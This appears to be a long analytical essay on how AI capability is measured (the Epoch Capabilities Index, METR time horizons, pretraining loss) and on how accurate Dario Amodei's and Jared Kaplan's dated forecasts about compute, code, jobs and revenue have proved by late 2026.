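Another reply was that customers may pay for the extra thinking if more RL lets a model finish longer and more valuable jobs. Ord thought ordinary subscribers might pay up to ten times as much per query, but not the thousandfold increase that he estimated a GPT generation's worth of extra thinking would require. He considered 100-fold or 1,000-fold increases more plausible for industrial uses such as coding, though he was sceptical even there. He also assumed a fixed training recipe in his calculations, as he had in his argument about pretraining, but companies keep finding better practice tasks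 and training methods.

### How the capability measures work

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score. Todd counts 37 of them in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* A combined score is necessary because no single test can measure progress for long enough. Epoch AI points out that, before GPT-5 came out, scores were already close to 100 percent on most of the tests on which GPT-3 could score at all.

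The method is item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability θ and each test a difficulty b and a slope a, and predicts a score of

σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose an old model scores 25 percent on an easy test and a newer one scores 50 percent. On a hard test, the newer model scores 25 percent and the newest scores 50 percent. If both tests have the same slope, the two gaps in ability are equal, and the formula predicts that the newest model would score 75 percent on the easy test, which it never took. Linking tests in this way extends the index from GPT-3.5 to the present. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a note on the method, Anthropic's in-house version of the index adds the company's own tests.

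Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 in November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. But a point has no natural meaning, so the step from 130 to 150 may differ in size from the step from 150 to 170.

METR uses a unit that is easier to grasp, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times people on software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. If a model completes 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks, its horizon is one hour.

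In his 2025 talk to young founders, Kaplan also extrapolated from this measure. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months. Kaplan said that within a few years models might do tasks that take people days, weeks or months, and that many models working together might eventually do the work of whole organisations.

The trend has since become steeper. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, up from 3.3-fold. The best public models reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour, and doubling every seven months would have raised it to only about seven hours.

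The slope of this trend is more trustworthy than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, since those times sometimes rest on a few attempts or on an estimate. Doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the slope on a logarithmic chart. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would change the slope.

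In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found a different problem, which is that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models passed through most of the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and the end of 2024, so part of the speed-up in those years may come from the scale used to measure it. This doesn't explain the fast growth since then.

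### When did the trends break?

The best score on the Epoch index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI, and METR's trend sped up by 40 percent that October. These dates roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the connection by fitting eight kinds of curve to early results and checking how well each predicted the following months. On three of four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so it is unclear whether progress sped up once or is speeding up continuously.

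The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that RL has not focused on such conditions. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

On 5 November 2026 METR, which had seen internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that training compute had not started growing faster, which counts against the view that extra research labour is useless without more compute. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check the rate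 of improvement more easily than its cause.

Even the slope is debatable. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's index, on which recent models gain 27 to 29 points a year. A sudden jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope about 1.6 times the old one, fits the points quite well. The scores are also imprecise. A commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) points out that Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2 a score of 177.1 in one document and Fable 5.2, the same underlying model, 179.4 in another. At the current pace, that difference equals a month of progress.

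nostalgebraist reads the same history without any help from AI researchers made of software. On this account the industry never sped up twice. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when it scaled up RL for reasoning, and OpenAI's models then set the frontier. Anthropic's slope roughly doubled in late 2025 and Anthropic took over the frontier. If the frontier had sped up twice it would now be moving at four times its original pace, and it isn't. Anthropic's break could simply be the same gain from RL, a year late.

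METR's findings offer some support for this. According to Davidson, METR thought that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, exactly when nostalgebraist places the break. But Anthropic's pretraining loss also began to fall faster in 2026, and RL does not lower that loss. Anthropic had also already been using RL. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the company's index scores for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet as 130, 133 and 140, all at about the same loss. That is a gain of about 15 points a year by February 2025 with no visible help from pretraining. A late expansion of RL probably explains part of Anthropic's break, and the redacted pages may well show how much.

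### Why loss and capability broke at different times

The same table includes four OpenAI models that show how loosely the two measures are connected.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, an objection of Kaplan's that 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports.

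The mismatch reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster but METR saw no break at that time in either the Epoch index or its own METR Capability Index. Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI do allow for a mild break. They rose by about 15 points a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, and by about 24 a year from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Given the margin of error on GPT-5.2 alone, the second rate could be anywhere from 18 to 27 points a year, which is still far from a sevenfold increase.

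On 5 December 2026 three METR researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered an explanation in a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. According to Techkoll, they think models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as well as in the quality of the underlying pretrained model. Neither index limits how much a model writes before answering, so scores on both depend on both qualities, whereas loss measures only the quality of the pretrained model.

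Suppose, with invented numbers, that until 2025 better use of tokens added 13 points a year to OpenAI's scores and better pretraining added 2. In 2026 the contribution from pretraining rises sevenfold, to 14, while the contribution from token use falls to 5. The total goes from 15 to 19 points a year, a change that is hard to distinguish from noise.

The explanation requires one source of progress to slow as the other speeds up. That need not be a coincidence, because the two compete for the same researchers and chips. OpenAI's research chief said the company had neglected pretraining while it worked on reasoning. METR or OpenAI could test the explanation by making every model answer immediately. If it is right, those scores should show the 2026 break but little of the 2024 one.

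More mundane explanations are possible. Loss on OpenAI's code may overstate the general improvement. dprkay suggests that capability indices may tend to produce straight lines because people build new tests in response to the latest models, and companies then train for those tests.

### Which ability arrives at which loss?

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be overall after pretraining. But no published formula connects a given loss with a particular ability, such as running a laboratory.

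Forecasters do better when they predict an intermediate measure first and choose a test that already exists. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* compared one-step forecasts, which predict a test score directly from compute or release date, with two-step forecasts, which first predict a model's general ability. In early 2025 it forecast that the best agents would solve 87 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, by the start of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 80.9 percent by then, so the forecast was good, though it depended on the test already existing.

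Amodei's experience is similar. He told Patel that since 2023 models had progressed from the level of a smart high school student to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work, roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two. But he wasn't sure he would have predicted "the specific direction of code", which became Anthropic's most important business.

Amodei also expects his doubt about tasks whose answers can't be checked to outlast his other doubts. He is very confident about tasks with checkable answers, and a little less so about planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. Patel thought this emphasis showed a lack of confidence that the models generalise. Amodei answered that they already generalise a good deal from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't, and that he is "almost sure" the rest will follow. If he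 is wrong, he said, models will do everything that can be checked, but "we don't fully get there" on the rest.

Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. These tasks need human judges, who are slow and disagree with one another, so there is no long series of results to extrapolate from. Novels, for example, have no equivalent of a unit test, and no one has measured a 50 percent success rate at planning a Mars mission.

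## How accurate have the leaders' dated forecasts been?

Amodei and Kaplan have made dated forecasts about measurable quantities, such as compute and revenue, and about abilities that are hard to measure. The table lists their main forecasts since 2018 and how each stood in early December 2026. All are Amodei's unless the table names Kaplan. Amodei made the 2018 forecast with Danny Hernandez, then a colleague at OpenAI.

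| Made | Forecast | Stated confidence | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Compute in the largest runs may keep doubling every 3.4 months | A "mistake to be confident" that it won't in the short term | Compute against date | Wrong: growth soon slowed |
| August 2023 | In two or three years, a model seems like an educated person in an hour's talk | "Could happen" | Progress between models | Right, though informally judged |
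| August 2023 | In two or three years, models could help with large biological attacks | Perhaps 50-50 | Progress between models | Unsettled |
| Mid-2024 | Training runs cost $10 billion to $100 billion by 2025 to 2027 | "I think" | Growth in spending | No public sign of it yet |
| Late 2024 | "Powerful AI" by 2026 or 2027 | A hunch | Eyeballed progress | Open |
| March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of code in three to six months | "I think" | Progress in coding | Wrong on most readings |
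| March 2025 | AI writes essentially all code in twelve months | "May" | Progress in coding | True of some engineers |
| May 2025 | Half of entry-level office jobs go within one to five years | "Could" | Judgement | Open until 2030 |
| Mid-2025 | Kaplan: AI does tasks lasting days, weeks or months within a few years | Might | METR's time horizons | Days reached |
| December 2025 | Kaplan: AI can do most office work in two to three years | None given | Judgement | Open until late 2028 |
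| December 2025 | Anthropic's revenue passes OpenAI's within a year | "Maybe" the likeliest outcome | Growth in revenue | Right |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's tenfold yearly growth slows somewhat in 2026 | A guess | Growth in revenue | Too close to call |
| February 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years | About 50 percent | Progress in capability | Open until 2029 |
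| February 2026 | The same within ten years | 90 percent | Progress in capability | Open until 2036 |

Four of these forecasts have fairly clear results. Two were right and two were wrong, and both of the wrong ones expected things to move faster than they did. Four results are too few to show whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable. Even with five forecasts made at 90 percent confidence, a forecaster who is right 90 percent of the time would get all five right 59 percent of the time, and one who is right only 70 percent of the time would still do so 17 percent of the time.

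### The compute trend of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Amodei and Hernandez, plotted the compute used in the largest training runs against the date. From AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017, compute grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period. Amodei and Hernandez chose compute because it is much easier to count than data or new ideas. They aimed to estimate each run's compute to within a factor of two or three.

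The next table extends their line from AlphaGo Zero to three later models.

| Model | Operations on the 2018 trend | Estimated operations | Trend too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^23 | 270 times |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 9 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^25 | 4,300 times |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 3 × 10^31 | 5 × 10^26 | 50,000 times |

The trend failed almost at once. GPT-3, the largest language model of its day, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had nearly three years earlier. Compute kept growing exponentially, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that for frontier language models it has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, which is fivefold growth a year, with a range of four- to sixfold. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run, growth was just under threefold a year. AlphaGo Zero was an unusually large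 run for its time, so trend lines that end with it overstate growth and those that start from it understate growth.

Their own figures also showed that the trend could not last long. They thought the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars and that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. If compute grew 11.5-fold a year and each dollar bought 1.4 times as much, the cost of the largest runs would grow about eightfold a year, from $5 million in 2018 to $1 trillion in less than six years. Outsiders noticed this within weeks. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth astoundingly fast and calculated that it could continue for at most 3.5 to 10 years unless the economy changed drastically.

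Amodei and Hernandez worded their forecast carefully. They expected an eventual limit on cost, said that past trends could not show how long this one would last, and advised people to prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018. That advice was good, but anyone who planned hardware purchases around the 3.4-month figure would have been wrong by a factor of hundreds within two years.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

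In August 2023, Patel asked Amodei when something like human-level AI would arrive. Amodei said that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person, even after an hour of conversation. He added that such a model might not be able to take over AI research or change the economy much, because companies need time to fit new tools into their work and being better than an average person is not enough to speed up the best experts.

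When they met again in February 2026, Patel told Amodei that he had been right, but said he felt unsatisfied because he had assumed such a system could automate much of office work. Amodei deserves credit for the date and for separating the two thresholds. But the forecast is easy to score generously because nobody ran the hour-long test. The closest published experiment, by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in 2025, used five-minute conversations. Judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to play a human character.

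Amodei was less accurate about how much compute and money progress would require. He told Patel in 2023 that RL for longer tasks would not need "a substantial amount of additional compute", yet by 2025 xAI was apparently spending as much compute on RL as on pretraining. He also expected spending on the largest models to rise by "like a factor of 100 or something", from roughly $100 million at the time. In mid-2024 he told the investor Nicolai Tangen that runs would cost $10 billion or even $100 billion in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, so even if the price of computing had not fallen, it would have cost far less than 100 times as much. A company could have finished a $10 billion run in 2026 without announcing it, but most of the Claude models released that year used less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute.

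Amodei's forecast about biological weapons is hard to score for a different reason. He said that Anthropic had spent about six months working with experts on the steps of an attack. Models in 2023 could supply a few of the steps missing from textbooks, but they often made things up. Based on how quickly models had been improving, he expected "a real problem" in two or three years, then put the chance at perhaps 50-50. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help to someone making such a weapon. That fits the forecast, but it does not show that the model could give such help.

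Dario Amodei's best-known forecast is about "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. On the Lex Fridman Podcast a month later, he said that if you "eyeball" how quickly models had gone from high school to undergraduate to doctoral level, you would expect it by 2026 or 2027. He added that he did not fully believe in extending the trend in a straight line, and complained that people would repeat the dates without the caveats.

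But Amodei himself later dropped some of the caveats. In February 2026 he told Patel that he had said "2026, maybe 2027", which turned the earliest date in the essay into the most likely one. He also said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. By then, Anthropic's official expectation was late 2026 or early 2027.

By December 2026, models had produced important new mathematics, and METR's time horizon had reached 27 hours at a 50 percent success rate, which covers the "days" in Amodei's definition but not the "weeks". Nobody had shown that one system outperforms Nobel prizewinners in most fields. Amodei offered a rougher test in February, when he said that everyone in Washington would know if the country of geniuses existed. The forecast had met neither test by early December, though 2027 was still to come.

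The two probabilities he gave Patel in February 2026, 50 percent within three years and 90 percent within ten, both match a constant chance of about 21 percent a year. Someone extending a curve should expect the event to become much more likely as the curve nears the threshold, so the figures look more like a general sense that it could happen at any time. They are also loose. Later in the same interview he described his confidence in the ten-year forecast as "99%, 95%", which would lower the implied chance of being wrong from 10 percent to 1 or 5 percent.

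### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. People still disagree about whether the first forecast came true, because he did not say whose code he meant or what counts as writing it. It is nonetheless one of his easiest forecasts to check, because it has a number and a deadline.

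| Whose code, and which code | 90 percent by September 2025? |
|---|---|
| All software companies | No |
| Code merged at Anthropic | No, perhaps half |
| Code merged by certain Anthropic teams | Yes |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Possibly |

An ordinary listener would probably have taken the forecast to cover the whole industry. Six months later, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI wrote about 40 percent of all code and 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached finished products. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but these estimates are so far below the forecast 90 percent that the grade is probably right.

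Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written about seven months after the forecast, considers the more favourable reading that Amodei meant only his own company. It estimates that AI wrote around half of the Anthropic code merged into a shared codebase, where colleagues might use it, and about 90 percent on a minority of teams. The estimate comes partly from private conversations with Anthropic employees, and Anthropic had published no figure to check it against.

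Amodei defended the forecast more strongly than this evidence supports. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. Soon afterwards he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that 90 percent was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff pressed him, he said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research blames him for the confusion, rather than the journalists who repeated his first answer. In February 2026 he told Patel that it had happened "at least at some places". He also said he had made the forecast eight or nine months earlier, though it had been about eleven. His dating would move the deadline to November or December 2025, by which time the forecast was much closer to the truth.

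Amodei's March 2025 forecast looks better if being late counts as a smaller error than being wrong altogether. By that standard, he was closer than anyone who dismissed the forecast outright at the time. Redwood Research expected AI to be writing 90 percent of merged code at Anthropic 9 to 15 months after the forecast, between December 2025 and June 2026. In January 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, had written no code for more than two months. Daring Fireball revisited the forecast on its first anniversary expecting to find it laughable, but *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei's main mistake was making the claim too glib.

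Redwood Research also tries to quantify the mistake. Amodei gave no probability, but "three to six months" suggests a best guess of about four and a half months, and perhaps 65 percent confidence that the forecast would come true within six. If so, he gave a 35 percent chance to what actually happened. One common rule scores a forecaster by the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, here 1.5 bits, and lower scores are better. A sceptic who had given the same result 80 percent would get 0.3 bits and beat him by 1.2, close to Redwood Research's margin of "a little over 1 bit". The result depends heavily on how the forecast is read. If Amodei meant only some teams at Anthropic, the forecast came true, and he would beat the sceptic by 1.7 bits, with 0.6 to the sceptic's 2.3.

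Amodei says people also misunderstood him as predicting that companies would need 90 percent fewer programmers. He described a series of steps to Patel: AI writes 90 percent of the lines, then all of them, then does 90 percent of a programmer's tasks, then all of them, and only later does demand for programmers fall by 90 percent. He called the first step "a very weak criterion", and he is right. If a programmer still writes 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 more, each worth a twentieth as much, AI writes 90 percent of the code but the programmer's useful output rises by only 45 percent. Meeting such a weak criterion late is therefore little evidence of foresight about anything that matters economically.

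### Jobs and office work

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push US unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. This forecast does not follow from a scaling curve, because it depends on how fast employers adopt AI, what new jobs appear and how governments respond. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that his record on questions like these "is terrible", though he didn't know of anyone with a great one. Because he said "could", low unemployment in May 2030, when the five years end, would not strictly refute the forecast.

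Kaplan told the Guardian in December 2025 that AI would be able to do most white-collar work in two to three years. This is easier to defend than a forecast of job losses, because AI could be able to do a job without anyone losing it. But he didn't say how to test the forecast, and "most white-collar work" is as open to interpretation as "the code".

Kaplan's earlier forecast from METR's time horizons is the easiest in the table to track. The current horizon of 27 hours is a little over three working days. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month of about 167 hours in the late summer of 2027. At the older rate of seven months, it would get there around the middle of 2028. Kaplan's forecast would be right either way, partly because "a few years" allows plenty of time. The forecast also extends a trend that someone else measures, which is an advantage because Kaplan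 can't later redefine a working month.

### Tenfold revenue growth

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown about tenfold every year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025. He called this growth "bizarre" and guessed that it would slow somewhat in 2026. Another tenfold increase would bring annualized revenue to about $100 billion by the end of 2026.

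*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports a run rate of about $81 billion on 31 October, up from roughly $71 billion a month earlier. Reaching $100 billion by the end of December would take growth of about 11 percent a month, less than October's 14 percent. The simple extrapolation may therefore prove more accurate than the more cautious guess by Anthropic's chief executive.

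The yearly figure doesn't show that growth slowed sharply after May. Fortune (2026) reports that the annualized rate had reached $47 billion that month. It had grown almost fivefold in about five months, but it grew only 1.7-fold in the next five, a pace of less than fourfold a year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company also returned to an operating loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus for the company's public share offering, thinks that Anthropic's models had lost ground to OpenAI's in those months and that growth was probably picking up again.

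A run rate also exaggerates slightly, since Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13, so one good month raises the figure for the whole year. Quarterly revenue, a more reliable measure, rose about twelvefold, from $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic warns investors that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

Amodei's forecast about OpenAI did well. He told Fortune in December 2025 that Anthropic's revenue passing OpenAI's within a year was "maybe even" the most likely outcome. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, far below Anthropic's October figure.

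### Musk, Karpathy and outside forecasters

Elon Musk, who has bachelor's degrees in physics and economics, has a much worse record. In 2016, he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Neither happened. In April 2024, he predicted AI smarter than any human by about the end of 2025 or within two years. The earlier date passed without such an AI. Musk did not derive these dates from a scaling curve, so they are weak evidence about extrapolation, but they do show that someone with a physics degree can still be too optimistic about deadlines.

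Andrej Karpathy, who also studied physics, told Patel in October 2025 that AI agents able to work like a human employee were about a decade away. He said his timelines were five to ten times longer than those he heard at San Francisco parties. He based his forecast on about 15 years of watching AI predictions and on a list of things agents still lacked, and did not draw a trend line either. It is too early to judge the ten-year forecast, but he underestimated how soon agents would become useful in his own work. In January 2026, he wrote that between November and December he had gone from writing about 80 percent of his code by hand to having agents write about 80 percent of it.

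Forecasters outside the companies have generally expected slower progress than Amodei, and before 2023 they usually underestimated its pace. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060, and such a large shift in one year makes these surveys a weak standard for judging other forecasts. In the autumn of 2025, Redwood Research checked the coding forecast and gave a median date of about 2032 for fully automating research engineering at the leading AI company, but considered a date before 2029 plausible. Amodei's February 2026 forecast of "one or two years" for end-to-end programming covers a narrower job but is still far more aggressive.

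### How well do technology trends usually extrapolate?

Two studies offer a base rate, the typical success of such forecasts across many technologies. For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas on cost and production data for 62 technologies, from chemicals to solar panels. They fitted each formula to the data available in earlier years and compared its forecasts with later data. The best was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. A generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as good. The square root of the logarithmic error grew steadily, by about 2.5 percent for each year further ahead.

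Wright's law is like a curve of loss against compute, while Moore's law is like a line plotted against time. The two were about equally accurate because production tended to grow exponentially, so production experience grew at a steady rate. When inputs stop growing steadily, the trend over time should fail first, as it did for OpenAI's loss.

Farmer and François Lafond worked out how far such forecasts should miss, using 53 technologies, in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift. In the simplest version, the variance of the error in a forecast τ years ahead is approximately

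K²(τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of the yearly random shocks and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from having measured the slope imperfectly, and it takes over once the forecast looks further ahead than the data look back.

A forecaster with only six years of data can be fairly confident about the next year but should have little confidence about the next decade. The typical error is about 1.1K for a forecast one year ahead, 3.5K for six years and 6K for twelve. These are errors in a logarithm, so if K corresponds to a factor of 1.5, the forecast is typically off by a factor of about 1.5 at one year, 4 at six years and 11 at twelve.

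*AI and compute* used about five and a half years of data, and extending its trend to Grok 4 takes nearly eight more. The formula gives a typical error of 4.3K, so a 50,000-fold miss would be typical only if the yearly shocks were a factor of about 12, as large as the yearly growth. The forecast did much worse than the record of these technologies would suggest, probably because the growth came from rapidly rising budgets, which can stop rising whenever funders decide not to spend more. METR's 2025 trend line missed in the other direction and was too low by a factor of about four by late 2026.

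The base rate probably overstates how accurate trend forecasts are, because researchers are more likely to keep long cost records for products that succeeded, and Farmer and Lafond left out technologies that showed no clear improvement. It also applies only to quantities with a historical record. Nobody has a yearly series for "country of geniuses", so forecasters must also decide which point on the trend line would count as its arrival, and the formula leaves out the error in that decision.

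### Incentives and self-fulfilling investment

Amodei's forecasts help his company sell its products and raise money. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell up to $64.4 billion in shares. By Mowshowitz's reading, its core plan is to have AI improve AI, with a warning that it will lose to rivals if this fails. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic has an incentive to exaggerate progress and to claim that past forecasts were right, while Anthropic's safety strategy requires people to trust what it tells them about AI. Redwood is less worried by aggressive predictions than by a reluctance to admit when they fail. It also praises Amodei for making short-term predictions at all, since punishing every miss would discourage forecasts that can be checked.

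Amodei's spending on compute gives some idea of how far he trusts the trend lines. Patel asked why, if a country of geniuses was so close, Anthropic did not buy as much computing power as it could. Amodei replied that data centres have to be ordered a year or two ahead. If he assumed tenfold growth and bought $1 trillion of compute a year for the end of 2027, the company would go bankrupt even with revenue of $800 billion, and "there's no hedge on earth" that could prevent it. He is fairly confident about the technology but thinks the revenue could follow anywhere from one to five years later. His answer is coherent, but it also means that he plans for growth well below the trend when his company is at stake.

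He answered the suspicion that AI companies fool themselves about how useful their tools are by pointing to commercial pressure. He told Patel that Anthropic is under so much of it that the company has "zero time for bullshit", and that it would not worry about rivals using its coding tools if those tools secretly made programmers slower. In 2023, he had been readier to doubt himself, saying that comparisons with the Manhattan Project might turn out to be "delusions of grandeur" and that it is "really easy to fool yourself".

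Incentives can also make a forecast come true. If investors believe that more compute will produce better models, they pay for the compute and the models improve. *AI and compute* attributed the trend mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. A spending trend can be almost entirely self-fulfilling because it measures what people choose to do, and a revenue trend can be partly so. Ehsan points out that some of the money Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic returns to them as payments for cloud computing, so part of the cloud boom might not exist without the investment. Those payments are a cost to Anthropic, however, and do not inflate its own sales. Investors' beliefs also do not change how far loss falls for a given amount of compute and a given training recipe.

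Anthropic has committed to spending far more than it currently earns. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. That averages about $108 billion a year, a third more than October's run-rate revenue of $81 billion. The company can pay, and the compute trend continues, if revenue keeps growing at even a fraction of its past pace. Otherwise, these commitments mean that a missed forecast would cause the kind of financial trouble Amodei described to Patel.

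More spending can sustain the trend only for a limited time. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute in frontier training runs grows fivefold. If both rates held, the share of new chips needed for one frontier run would double every year, and a share of 1 percent would reach 100 percent in less than seven years. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to keep growing faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. After that, their growth would depend on total chip production. Faster growth in production would require dramatic economic changes, because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.
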